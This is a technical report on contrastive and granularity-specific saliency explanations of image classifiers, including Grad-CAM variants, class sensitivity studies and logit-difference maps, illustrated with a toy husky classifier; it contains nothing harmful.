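# Contrastive and granularity-specific saliency explanations of image classifiers

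## What is a saliency map, and which question does it answer?

A saliency map is a heat map over an image that marks how much each region counts towards a chosen output of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters why a particular photograph was classified as "husky". A saliency map partly answers that question by highlighting regions of the photograph, such as the dog's muzzle or the snow behind it. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification*, describe saliency maps as the dominant way to explain a single decision in computer vision.

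The usual saliency map marks the evidence for whichever class the model predicted, such as "husky". A reader may instead want to know why the model predicted husky rather than malamute, or what evidence supports the broader class "dog". Contrastive saliency explanations compare the prediction with an alternative. Granularity-specific ones set how broad a category the explanation concerns, from a single breed up to dogs in general. An explanation can be both contrastive and granularity-specific.

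### From picture to probabilities

A classifier network ends in one raw score per class, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, so that people can treat them as probabilities. With $z_c$ for the logit of class $c$ and $p_c$ for its probability:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities where they were, because the extra factor cancels between the top and the bottom of the fraction. A single logit therefore fixes nothing about the probabilities; only the gaps between logits do. Dividing one probability by another makes the gap visible. The sums cancel, and

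$$\log\frac{p_A}{p_B} = z_A - z_B$$

This quantity is the log-odds of A against B.

For example, a toy classifier has four classes and detects three features, each in a separate part of the image. In one photograph of a husky, the muzzle has an activation (a strength of detection) of 2, the blue eyes have 1 and the pointed ears have 1. The classifier computes each class's score by multiplying these activations by that class's weights and adding the results.

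| Class | Muzzle weight | Blue eyes weight | Pointed ears weight | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.879 |
| Malamute | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.119 |
| Tabby | -1 | 0 | 1 | -1 | 0.0003 |
| Siamese | -1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.002 |

The husky logit, for instance, is 2×2 + 2×1 + 1×1 = 7. The muzzle separates dogs from cats, and blue eyes separate the husky and the Siamese from the other two classes. The ears don't help separate the classes, because they have the same weight in all four. The log-odds of husky against malamute are 7 − 5 = 2, or odds of about 7.4 to 1. The log-odds of husky against Siamese are 6, or odds of about 400 to 1.

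### How the main families of method work

In a linear scorer like this one, each feature contributes its weight times its activation, as *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* notes. The plain husky map of the toy classifier is muzzle 4, eyes 2, ears 1, which add up to the logit of 7. A deep network passes the image through many nonlinear layers that recombine the signal, so there is no such obvious way to split its logit among the features. The families of saliency methods differ in how they produce a split.

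The simplest method uses gradients. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented a saliency map for a given image and class based on the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel changed a little. For the toy husky, the gradient is the weights, 2, 2 and 1. It measures sensitivity but doesn't account for how strongly each feature is present. Multiplying the weights by the activations gives 4, 2 and 1 again.

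Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each of which records where in the image some pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose this layer because it still knows roughly where things are while already responding to object parts. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at grid position $(i,j)$, $Z$ for the number of positions and $y^c$ for the score of class $c$ before softmax. The method averages the gradient of the score over each feature map, which gives one weight per map, and then sums the maps with those weights:

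$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so only regions that raise the class score remain. The resulting map is blurry because Grad-CAM stretches a coarse grid over the whole picture. In VGG, a standard network of the time, the grid is 14 by 14 cells.

Integrated Gradients starts from a worry about purely local slopes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) proposes to begin at a baseline image $x'$ that contains no information, such as an all-black one, and to move in a straight line to the real image $x$, collecting the gradients on the way. Pixel $i$ receives

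$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

where $F$ is the output under explanation. The attributions then add up exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property with the name completeness.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which redistributes the class score backward through the network, layer by layer, under a conservation rule. *What is relevant in a text document?* explains that the relevances in every layer sum to the score of the class in question, and that the procedure runs separately for each possible class. It usually starts from the score before softmax.

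Perturbation methods cover part of the image and see how the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) occluded portions of the image, and *RISE* (2018) uses thousands of random masks. These methods don't need access to the inside of the network, so they work with any classifier, neural or not. But they take a lot of computing time; according to Gomez and Mouchère, *RISE* needs about 8,000 runs of the network per image at a resolution of only 7 by 7.

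All of these methods give the same map on the toy classifier, 4, 2 and 1, provided that the gradient is multiplied by the activation and that zero represents an absent feature. For Grad-CAM, the three features are treated as three feature maps, each active at one spot, and the logits sum over them. On real networks the families of methods disagree, sometimes badly. Because they agree on the toy classifier, any differences between its maps come only from the choice of what to explain.

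### Every map explains some score

Gomez and Mouchère write that this kind of explanation should help a user see why the model reached one decision and not another. But the post-hoc methods in their tutorial, which work on an already trained model, all start from the score of a single class, with no reference to the other decision.

Gradient methods differentiate a number, relevance propagation passes a number back through the network, and perturbation methods measure how a number changes when the image is altered. This report calls that number the explained score. It can be one logit, one probability, a difference between two logits or a sum over ten. Selvaraju and colleagues state that the score in Grad-CAM may be any differentiable output, and they use words in a caption and answers to questions as well as classes. The choice of explained score determines which question the map answers,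 and the rest of the method can stay the same.

Even for the same class, explaining the logit is different from explaining the probability. The plain husky map gives the ears a 1 because they add 1 to the husky logit. But they also add 1 to every other logit, so they don't change the probability of husky, and an attribution of that probability should give them zero.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, use this to argue against explaining logits. Suppose a second round of training produces the same toy classifier, except that every class now weights the ears at 10. All logits go up by 9, but the probabilities do not change on this image or any other, so the two classifiers behave identically. The plain husky map, however, is now muzzle 4, eyes 2, ears 10, and its brightest spot is a feature that does not help distinguish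 between classes. Lerma and Lucas point out that training constrains the probabilities but not a shift common to all logits. One could reply that the problem is explaining a single logit, not using logits at all, because the extra ear weight cancels in the log-odds of husky against malamute.

Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for Grad-CAM, because the gradient of a probability approaches zero when the model is almost certain, and probabilities for methods that integrate along a path, such as Integrated Gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the opposite pattern: methods related to Grad-CAM did better when they explained probabilities, and integration methods did better with logits. Lerma and Lucas argue from algebra and a few example pictures, while the benchmark measures performance, so the benchmark seems the better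 guide to which setting scores well. But a user can't choose between the settings on performance alone, because they explain different things. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) reports that most methods use logits, but that the choice is still debated.

### The masking test

Researchers call a saliency map faithful to the degree that it reflects what drives the model's output, and a map can look convincing without being faithful. They commonly check faithfulness with a masking test. *RISE* proposed the best-known form, called deletion. This test removes the pixels that the map ranks highest, then the next highest, and so on, and records the probability of the class at each step. If the map has found the pixels that matter, the probability falls steeply and the area under the probability curve is small. A companion test, insertion, starts with an empty image and adds the pixels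 in the same order, so a fast rise and a large area are good.

The toy classifier illustrates the procedure. Its plain husky map ranks the muzzle first, then the eyes, then the ears. Setting the muzzle to zero lowers the probability of husky from 0.879 to 0.440. Removing the eyes as well lowers it to 0.25, which is chance level for four classes, and removing the ears changes nothing further. The area under this curve is about 0.42, on a scale where a constant probability of 1 would give 1. Reversing the ranking would remove the ears first, which changes nothing, and give a larger area of about 0.65, so the test correctly scores the original map as better.

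Deletion and insertion can rank maps differently, since sharp, concentrated maps tend to do well on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the original picture, while insertion starts from a black image that resembles nothing the model normally sees. The paper's own method also leads on deletion, so this preference is not entirely impartial.

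A further limit, more important here, is that a test recording only the probability of husky cannot show which rival class a feature counts against. In the toy classifier, removing only the muzzle lowers husky to 0.440 and raises Siamese to the same value. Removing only the eyes lowers husky by a similar amount, to 0.499, but raises malamute to 0.499 instead.

### Fact and foil

Philosophers of explanation met the same problem long before saliency maps existed. Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), made the set of alternatives part of the why-question itself, so that the same words can pose different questions. Peter Lipton supplied the terms that the machine learning literature adopted. In "why P rather than Q?", P is the fact, which happened, and Q is the foil, which did not. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example of Elmo,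 who drank water because he was thirsty. His thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea, because thirst would have led to tea just as well. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019), a review of over 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences, brought these ideas to researchers who build explanations. In Miller's example, citing the six legs is enough to explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", but explaining the label "beetle" without a foil requires citing everything that makes it a beetle.

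Miller concludes from this that contrastive explanations are often easier to give and to understand, because only the difference between the two cases matters. He also warns that two complete explanations side by side, one for the fact and one for the foil, are not yet a contrastive explanation, because nobody has worked out the difference. This warning applies directly to saliency maps. People often leave the foil unstated, and Lipton showed that the obvious default, "rather than not-P", again requires all the causes of P. Miller also reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that some why-questions have no foil. They hold that these questions ask about a plain fact and come from curiosity, while contrastive questions tend to follow a surprise. If they are right, the ordinary "why husky?" map is a legitimate answer to a plain-fact question, though not to every why-question.

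The choice of foil changes which parts of a picture are relevant. *Visual Explainability in Machine Learning*, a lecture course by Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2023), uses a photograph of a spoonbill, a pink wading bird. To explain why it is a spoonbill, one points to the pink round body and the straight beak. To explain why it is a spoonbill rather than a flamingo, which is also pink, one points to the neck, which lacks an S-shape. If the foil is a fox, the neck, beak, body and legs all differ, so the question hardly limits which features are relevant. This fits Lipton's condition that a sensible foil should share most of its history with the fact, so that the differences stand out.

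### Two axes and five questions

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen et al., AAAI 2026) arranges the questions a saliency map can answer along two axes, reference frame and granularity. The reference frame is what the explanation compares the prediction with. An explanation is pointwise if it makes no comparison and contrastive if it compares the prediction with a foil. The granularity is how broad the explained category is, which can be a single class such as husky or a group of classes such as dog. In the paper's example, a map that highlights fur texture may be relevant to telling a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat, so a viewer who does not know which question the map answers can easily misread it.

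The scheme of Elisha and colleagues yields five questions. For methods that had no contrastive or group version, they also specify which score replaces the single class score. In the table, $f_c$ is the model's score for class $c$, and $G$ and $H$ are different groups.

| Question | Example | Reference frame | Explained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why A? | Why husky? | None | $f_A$ |
| Why A and not B? | Why husky and not malamute? | One other class | $f_A - f_B$ |
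| Why A and not the rest of its group? | Why husky and not some other dog? | The other members of the group | $f_A - \sum_{c \in G,\, c \neq A} f_c$ |
| Why the group? | Why dog? | None | $\sum_{c \in G} f_c$ |
| Why this group and not that one? | Why dog and not cat? | Another group | $\sum_{c \in G} f_c - \sum_{c \in H} f_c$ |

The right-hand column is the principle of the explained score put to work. Elisha and colleagues take a method's core computation, such as the backward pass of Grad-CAM, and run it on a different number. For their contrastive Grad-CAM the number is a difference of logits, which makes it the log-odds of A against B. They also drop the final ReLU, because in a comparison the regions that favour the foil are informative too. (With only two dogs in the toy classifier, "malamute" and "the rest of the dogs" are the same foil. They come apart as soon as there is a third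 breed.)

The scheme is a useful way to sort questions and is more explicit than what came before, but not every question fits neatly on its two axes. "Why husky and not some other dog?" has a single class as its fact and a group as its foil, so it has no single granularity, and Elisha and colleagues place it between the corners of their diagram. The grid also covers only questions about one image, which leaves out natural questions such as why the model labelled one photograph husky and a very similar one malamute. The same paper proposes new masking scores for the contrastive and group questions and compares ten methods on them, but the sorting of questions does not depend on the results.

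### A foil is not a baseline image

"Baseline" has two meanings here. Elisha and colleagues describe the reference frame as the "baseline or alternative hypothesis" behind an explanation. In Integrated Gradients, the baseline is an input, usually a black image, that represents the absence of evidence. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) defines it as an uninformative reference to which the model gives a score near zero. A foil is instead an output, another class that the model might have assigned to the same image.

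Because Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, the attributions in its map for husky sum to the difference between the husky score on the photograph and the husky score on the black image. The map therefore compares two images for a single class, whereas answering "Why husky and not malamute?" requires comparing two classes on the same photograph. Van Bouwel and Weber make much the same distinction when they separate contrasts between objects from contrasts between the properties of one object. Because it keeps the class fixed, Integrated Gradients counts as pointwise in the scheme of Elisha and colleagues, even though it relies on a comparison.

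The baseline image still affects the map, independently of any rival class. Each pixel's attribution includes the factor $x_i - x'_i$. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that with a baseline of zero, this factor suppresses the attribution of every pixel whose value is close to zero. A husky's black nose could therefore decide the classification and remain dark on the map. Random noise is one alternative baseline, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) cautions that the choice can matter a good deal. An explanation can have both a baseline and a foil, as when Integrated Gradients is run on the difference between the husky and malamute logits, starting from a black image. Changing the foil from malamute to Siamese would change the question, whereas changing the baseline to noise would change how the method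 measures the presence of a feature.

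## Does an ordinary saliency map say anything specific to the class it names?

The title "husky" above a saliency map suggests that the bright regions are what makes the dog a husky. That holds only if the method has class sensitivity, meaning that its map changes when one explains a different class on the same photograph. In the toy classifier, multiplying weights by activations gives these four maps for the one husky photograph:

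| Map for | Muzzle | Blue eyes | Pointed ears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Malamute | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Tabby | -2 | 0 | 1 |
| Siamese | -2 | 2 | 1 |

The husky and malamute maps differ only at the eyes, and both are brightest at the muzzle, so a viewer who looks only at the brightest spot can't tell them apart. The tabby map looks completely different because the muzzle counts against tabby. How specific a map seems therefore depends partly on the class one compares it with.

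### Why neighbouring classes get similar maps

For Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, a short calculation shows where the similarity comes from. In many networks, an average-pooling step reduces each feature map of that layer to its mean, and a linear classifier multiplies the means by weights $w^c_k$ and adds them up with a constant $b_c$:

$$z_c = \sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij} + b_c \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha^c_k = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

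Grad-CAM's channel weights are thus the classifier's own weights for the class, up to a constant, as Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, point out. The feature maps $A^k$ come from the image and are the same for every class. Before the ReLU, the maps for classes $c$ and $d$ differ by

$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k \left(w^c_k - w^d_k\right)A^k$$

Two classes with nearly equal weights therefore get nearly equal maps on any image. (In VGG, several further layers sit between the last convolution and the logits, so the equality is not exact there.)

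Zhang and colleagues compared such weights between classes in classifiers they trained on fine-grained categories. Most pairs of classes had dissimilar weights, but each class had a few others close to it. One pair with similar weights is the blue grosbeak and the grandala, two blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour. On a photograph of a grosbeak, the Grad-CAM maps for the two species are almost identical and concentrate on the body.

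### A component that every class shares

Neighbouring classes get similar maps because their weights are similar. A component that raises every logit by the same amount, as the pointed ears do, can make the maps of all classes alike. Srinivas and Fleuret showed the general result in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*: such components can be used to change a logit's gradients arbitrarily without changing the classifier's predictions.

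Oh and Noh, in *Beyond Softmax*, work out the consequence for maps that weight feature maps in the manner of Grad-CAM. Add a constant $\delta$ to the weight of feature map $i$ for every class. Every logit then rises by $\delta$ times the mean of that feature map, which leaves the probabilities alone, but the map for each class, before the ReLU, becomes

$$L'^c = L^c + \delta A^i$$

The shift adds the same image to every class's map, and as $\delta$ grows, that image dominates all of the maps. With the ears at weight 10, all four toy maps are brightest at the ears. A negative shift can instead leave a map blank. Subtracting 3 from every weight in the toy classifier changes the husky map to muzzle -2, eyes -1, ears -2. The ReLU sets all three values to zero, while the probability of husky stays at 0.879. Oh and Noh call this effect sign collapse.

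The same thing can happen in a full-size network. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) took a VGG19, summed the activations in the top left cell of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The altered network has the same outputs as the original, but Grad-CAM on its logits highlights the top left corner of the picture for both "soccer ball" and "maze". Grad-CAM on the probabilities gives the same maps as before.

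Lerma and Lucas distinguish this from a network that has learned the wrong cue. If a classifier recognises horses by a watermark in the photographs, the watermark influences its probabilities, so a map that highlights it is correct and exposes a fault in the model. The corner has no such influence in the altered VGG19, so the fault lies in the map.

Because training does not constrain such a shift, they think a similar distortion could conceivably arise unintentionally. The shared component may not grow large in the final linear layer, however, because many training recipes include weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all weights, and nothing in the loss pushes the shared component back up. The additive-shift argument proves that a map of one logit can contain material irrelevant to the decision, but not that this is why maps overlap in ordinary networks.

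Explaining the probability rather than the logit avoids the problem. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* shows an image in which the probability version of Grad-CAM leaves a boxer dog unmarked when explaining a different class. Grad-CAM is defined using logits, but Lerma and Lucas found implementations that use probabilities, so two maps labeled "Grad-CAM" may differ in this respect.

Oh and Noh instead propose freezing the trained network, attaching a second classifier that makes an independent yes-or-no judgement for each class, and drawing the map from that classifier. Because the judgements are independent, they rule out a common shift. To test the maps, they kept only the highlighted parts of each picture and measured how much the class score fell. For the basic class activation map, their method cut the average loss from 44% to 14% on the ResNet-50 network with photographs of 200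 bird species, but raised it from 31% to 44% on VGG-16 with photographs of cars. A more basic concern is that the new map describes the added classifier, while the original one still makes the decision.

### Zebra, elephant and the least likely class

Several groups have tested whether saliency maps are class-specific in practice. In an early test, *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to photographs containing both a zebra and an elephant, with VGG16 as the classifier. The zebra and elephant maps were practically the same, and each marked both animals. The paper's contrastive version of the method did separate them. On ordinary photographs and three different networks, the standard maps for the top three classes also looked almost identical to one another and to a joint map for ten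 random classes from the top hundred.

Gu and colleagues attribute this to the ReLU and max-pooling layers, where the image determines which units relevance can pass through. A ReLU unit that outputs zero receives no relevance on the way back. A max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, returns relevance only to the unit that supplied that value. Neither step depends on the class being explained, so relevance reaches the same pixels whichever class it starts from. This argument establishes which pixels receive relevance, but not how much each receives. Gu and colleagues saw in the pictures that the amounts also look alike, but did not measure this. In all layers above the first, they used a rule that passes relevance along positive weights only, so the result may not extend to every version of relevance propagation.

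Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, measured class sensitivity on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. For each one, they used VGG16 to produce a map for the most likely class and a map for the least likely. They then computed the rank correlation of the two maps, which is 1 if both rank the pixels in the same order and -1 if one order reverses the other. Guided backpropagation and excitation backpropagation scored close to 1 at every layer, so their maps hardly depend on the class. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative signals on the backward pass, and excitation backpropagation passes a fixed total of signal back through the network. Grad-CAM scored below zero.

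Rebuffi and colleagues treat zero correlation as the ideal, because the least likely class is not in the picture and its map should therefore be uninformative. The toy classifier suggests this is too strict. Its least likely class is tabby, and the tabby map ranks the three regions in the reverse order of the husky map, which gives a correlation of -1. Both maps are right, since the muzzle counts for husky and against tabby. A negative score for Grad-CAM is therefore not a defect in itself.

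Other studies from the same period mostly agree. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) made a similar comparison on two datasets and two networks. Grad-CAM, *RISE* and occlusion scored near or below zero, while guided backpropagation came last, with almost the same map for "cat" and "bed". *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) found that guided backpropagation and two other backward-pass methods drew very similar maps for a dog and a cat in one picture. It also notes that one of these methods, deep Taylor decomposition, returns a blank map for any class with a negative logit. Measured differences between maps can therefore be misleading, because a blank map is far from a normal one even though the method has found nothing specific to either class.

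Sources disagree on whether plain gradients are class-sensitive. *Robust Explainability* (2021) compared seven methods on one image and listed plain gradients among the exceptions that responded to a change of class, whereas Gu and colleagues list them among the insensitive methods.

### The two leading classes

Grad-CAM does well when the comparison is with the least likely class, but few people would ask why a model chose "husky" over "black widow spider". In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) compare the model's two highest-ranked classes, which is a harder and more relevant test. For each image, they take the brightest 5% of pixels in each class's map and compute the share that the two maps have in common. They tested Grad-CAM and four related methods on four convolutional networks, with up to 1,000 correctly classified validation images per network and dataset.

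Williamson and colleagues used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, with the null hypothesis that the median overlap is 50% or more. A small p-value means that overlaps as low as the observed ones would be unlikely if that hypothesis were true. The table below gives the p-values for networks trained on ImageNet. DenseNet-201 has two columns because they took maps from two of its layers.

| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, final normalisation layer |
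|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | 1 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |

Grad-CAM passes only on DenseNet, and only at the last convolution. With DenseNet tested at that layer, ten of the twenty combinations of method and network pass. Williamson and colleagues write that widely used methods produce nearly identical maps whatever the class, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support.

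Changing the layer reverses the DenseNet result for four of the five methods. Williamson and colleagues trained five DenseNets from different random starting points on a second dataset, CIFAR-100, and all five passed at the last convolution, so the reversal is not an accident of training. They observe that fewer than 20 channels are active at that layer on average, compared with several hundred in the other networks, and conclude that DenseNet has learned a compact set of class-specific features.

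A simpler explanation is that a map from DenseNet's last convolution covers only a small part of what the classifier uses. Each layer adds 32 new channels to those of the layers before it, and the final normalisation layer passes all 1,920 to the classifier. The normalisation layer is therefore the closer counterpart to the last layer of the other networks, and DenseNet's results at that layer match those of ResNet-50 for every method in the table.

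Grad-CAM has a different problem at layers nearer the input. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that its averaged gradients give every location the same channel weights, whatever that location contains. If the feature maps respond to both dogs and cats, as earlier layers tend to, the map marks both. In their test of whether the brightest point falls on the named object, Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 did worse at most layers than pointing at the centre of the picture.

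### What the 50% threshold can show

Two random sets, each containing 5% of the pixels, would overlap by 5% on average. The threshold is ten times that, so passing shows only that a method's maps usually share less than half of their brightest pixels. Williamson and colleagues call the threshold lenient.

Failing to reject a null hypothesis does not normally show that it is true, but in a one-sided test, a p-value that rounds to 1 means that the overlaps lie mostly above 50% and that a test in the opposite direction would be significant. The Grad-CAM results on ResNet-50 and VGG-19 are therefore evidence that the two maps usually share more than half of their brightest pixels. The p-value of 0.87 on ConvNeXt is inconclusive. None of the p-values measures how large the overlap is, because with hundreds of images even a median slightly off 50% can produce an extreme value.

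The test also compares only the brightest 5% of each map. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's grid is 7 by 7 for a standard-size image, so 5% of the area is about two and a half cells. The overlap therefore mostly reflects whether the two maps peak in the same place. Maps that do can still differ elsewhere, as the husky and malamute maps do at the eyes.

### When overlap is faithful

Saliency maps for two classes can overlap heavily and both be correct. In Zhang and colleagues' account of the two birds, the blue body raises the logits of both species, so a faithful map of either logit has to include the body. The muzzle likewise adds 4 to both the husky and malamute logits. Keeping only the brightest region of each toy map gives 100% overlap, although both maps are exactly correct. The two leading classes for a photograph are often closely related, so shared features may explain some of the overlap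 that Williamson and colleagues measured.

Their own masking results are consistent with that. On VGG-19, they masked the brightest 5% of pixels and recorded how far the model's confidence fell. All four methods that had failed the overlap test produced larger average drops than the two that had passed, Grad-CAM++ and the paper's proposed contrastive method, CASE. Some of the differences are too small to be reliable, and the pattern does not recur on ResNet-50 or ConvNeXt. Still, the regions that the maps share evidently affect the model's confidence, and low overlap does not guarantee faithfulness.

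This defence does not cover every case. The zebra and the elephant stand in different parts of the picture, and it is hard to see how the zebra's stripes could be evidence for an elephant. The near-identical maps that Gu and colleagues obtained therefore point to a fault in the method. With an additive shift, the map correctly shows that the ears raise the husky logit, but part of that logit has no effect on the decision.

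Even where the overlap is faithful, the map of the grosbeak does not show a birdwatcher what distinguishes it from a grandala. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such maps are weak on similar classes because they explain the logit of a single class.

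## How can a map show why the model chose one class rather than a named other?

To answer "Why husky and not malamute?", a saliency method can explain the difference between the two logits, which is the log-odds of husky against malamute. Evidence that raises both logits equally leaves this difference unchanged and so drops out of the map. Write $c$ for the predicted class, $d$ for the foil, $a_j$ for the activation of feature $j$ and $w_j$ for its weights. In a linear scorer such as the toy classifier,

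$$z_c - z_d = \sum_j \left(w^c_j - w^d_j\right)a_j$$

Each entry of the contrastive map is therefore the entry for the predicted class minus the entry for the foil.

| Question | Muzzle | Blue eyes | Pointed ears | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why husky? | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Why husky and not malamute? | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Why husky and not Siamese? | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Why husky and not tabby? | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

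The contrastive map depends on the foil. The muzzle is the brightest region of the plain map, disappears when the foil is a malamute, and is the only region left when the foil is a Siamese. Its value against the Siamese is 6 rather than 4 because it adds 4 to the husky logit and subtracts 2 from the Siamese logit. The ears disappear from all three contrasts.

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, prove that in a classifier with only two classes the probability depends on the logit difference and nothing else. With more classes, one difference fixes only the odds between two of them. If the Siamese logit rose, the probability of husky would fall, but the odds of husky against malamute would stay at 7.4 to 1. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, write out the general case:

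$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sum_i e^{-(z_c - z_i)}}$$

The probability thus depends on the differences between the chosen class and all the others, and a map for one named foil covers only one term of the sum. They also point out that the ordinary map is already contrastive for a two-class network with a single output, because its one logit is the log-odds of the two classes.

### Grad-CAM on a difference of logits

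Contrastive Grad-CAM runs the photograph through the network once and records the feature maps and the logits. It subtracts the malamute logit from the husky logit and starts the backward pass from the result. Averaging the gradient over each feature map gives one weight per map, and because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients,

$$\alpha^{c,d}_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial (z_c - z_d)}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \alpha^c_k - \alpha^d_k$$

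The last step adds up the feature maps, multiplied by these weights. Feature maps that matter equally to both classes get a weight near zero. In the blue grosbeak photograph, the version by Zhang and colleagues highlights the wing, where the bird differs from the grandala.

The procedure can use the network's weights for the malamute class, so it doesn't need a picture of a malamute. Piland and colleagues measured about 50 milliseconds per map, compared with 52 for Grad-CAM. One of their variants uses the class with the highest of the other logits as the foil, so the user doesn't have to name one.

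### Subtracting before or after the cut-off

Grad-CAM ends with a ReLU that sets negative values to zero, so subtracting two finished maps is not the same as subtracting the weights. The toy map for Siamese is muzzle -2, eyes 2, ears 1. The ReLU changes it to 0, 2, 1, and subtracting that from the husky map gives 4, 0, 0 instead of the correct 6, 0, 0, because the ReLU has removed the muzzle's evidence against Siamese. A region that lowers the husky logit by 1 and the foil's by 5 favours husky by 4, but it is blank in both finished maps and therefore in their difference.

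Software often makes this worse by rescaling each map so that its brightest point equals 1. The husky map then becomes 1, 0.5, 0.25 and the Siamese map 0, 1, 0.5. Their difference is 1, -0.5, -0.25, which suggests that the eyes and ears favour the Siamese, although they do not separate the two classes. Zhang and colleagues show pictures in which subtracting finished maps gives a noisy result and subtracting weights gives a clean one.

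Whether to keep the final ReLU is a separate choice. Selvaraju and colleagues added it because negative regions probably belong to other categories, and without it their maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class. In a contrast, though, a negative region is evidence for the foil. In the toy example, the scores for "Why malamute and not Siamese?" are 6 for the muzzle, -2 for the eyes and 0 for the ears. With the ReLU, the map shows only the muzzle, so a viewer can't see that the blue eyes favour the Siamese.

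Both Piland and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues still keep the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues can recover the half it removes by reversing the comparison. They compute a second map from the foil's logit minus the predicted class's logit, and this map marks traits of the foil in the same photograph.

Without a cut-off, the order of the steps no longer matters. Setpal and Liu build their ContrastiveCAMs by subtracting one uncut class map from another. They make the class maps with HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies each cell of a feature map by the gradient at that cell rather than by the average gradient. When the network ends in a linear classifier without bias terms, the cells of a HiResCAM map sum to that class's logit, so the cells of the contrastive map sum to the log-odds between the two classes.

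Setpal and Liu prove that any image added to all the class maps cancels in the contrast. They also prove that a cell whose value is zero in the contrasts with every other class does not influence the probabilities. This guarantee does not extend to the pixels directly beneath the cell, because the cell belongs to the network's last grid and draws on a wide area of the photograph.

They present these properties as an advantage over methods based on Grad-CAM, including that of Piland and colleagues. For the ResNet-50 networks in their main experiments, the advantage depends only on the ReLU. Average pooling gives every cell of a feature map the same gradient, so averaging the gradients changes nothing. On networks with several layers after the last convolution, such as VGG, the averaging also makes the two methods differ.

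The same paper uses contrastive maps to train networks, by penalising the parts of the map that fall on the background. On ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds, this raised accuracy from 74.8% to 75.8%, while two earlier methods that guide ordinary maps reached 73.8% and 74.8%. Setpal and Liu suspect that those methods fail because a network can change the map of a single logit without changing its predictions. That cannot be the whole explanation, because both earlier methods did better than ordinary training when the experiment was repeated with a finer grid of 14 by 14 cells, although the contrastive method was still the most accurate, at 76.8%.

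### Pushing the prediction towards the foil

An earlier method produces almost the same map in a different way. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) ask how the network would have to change to call a spoonbill a flamingo. During training, a loss function measures how far the output is from the correct label, and its gradient shows how to reduce the error. They compute this loss as if the foil, flamingo, were the correct label, and use its gradient in Grad-CAM in place of the gradient of the class score.

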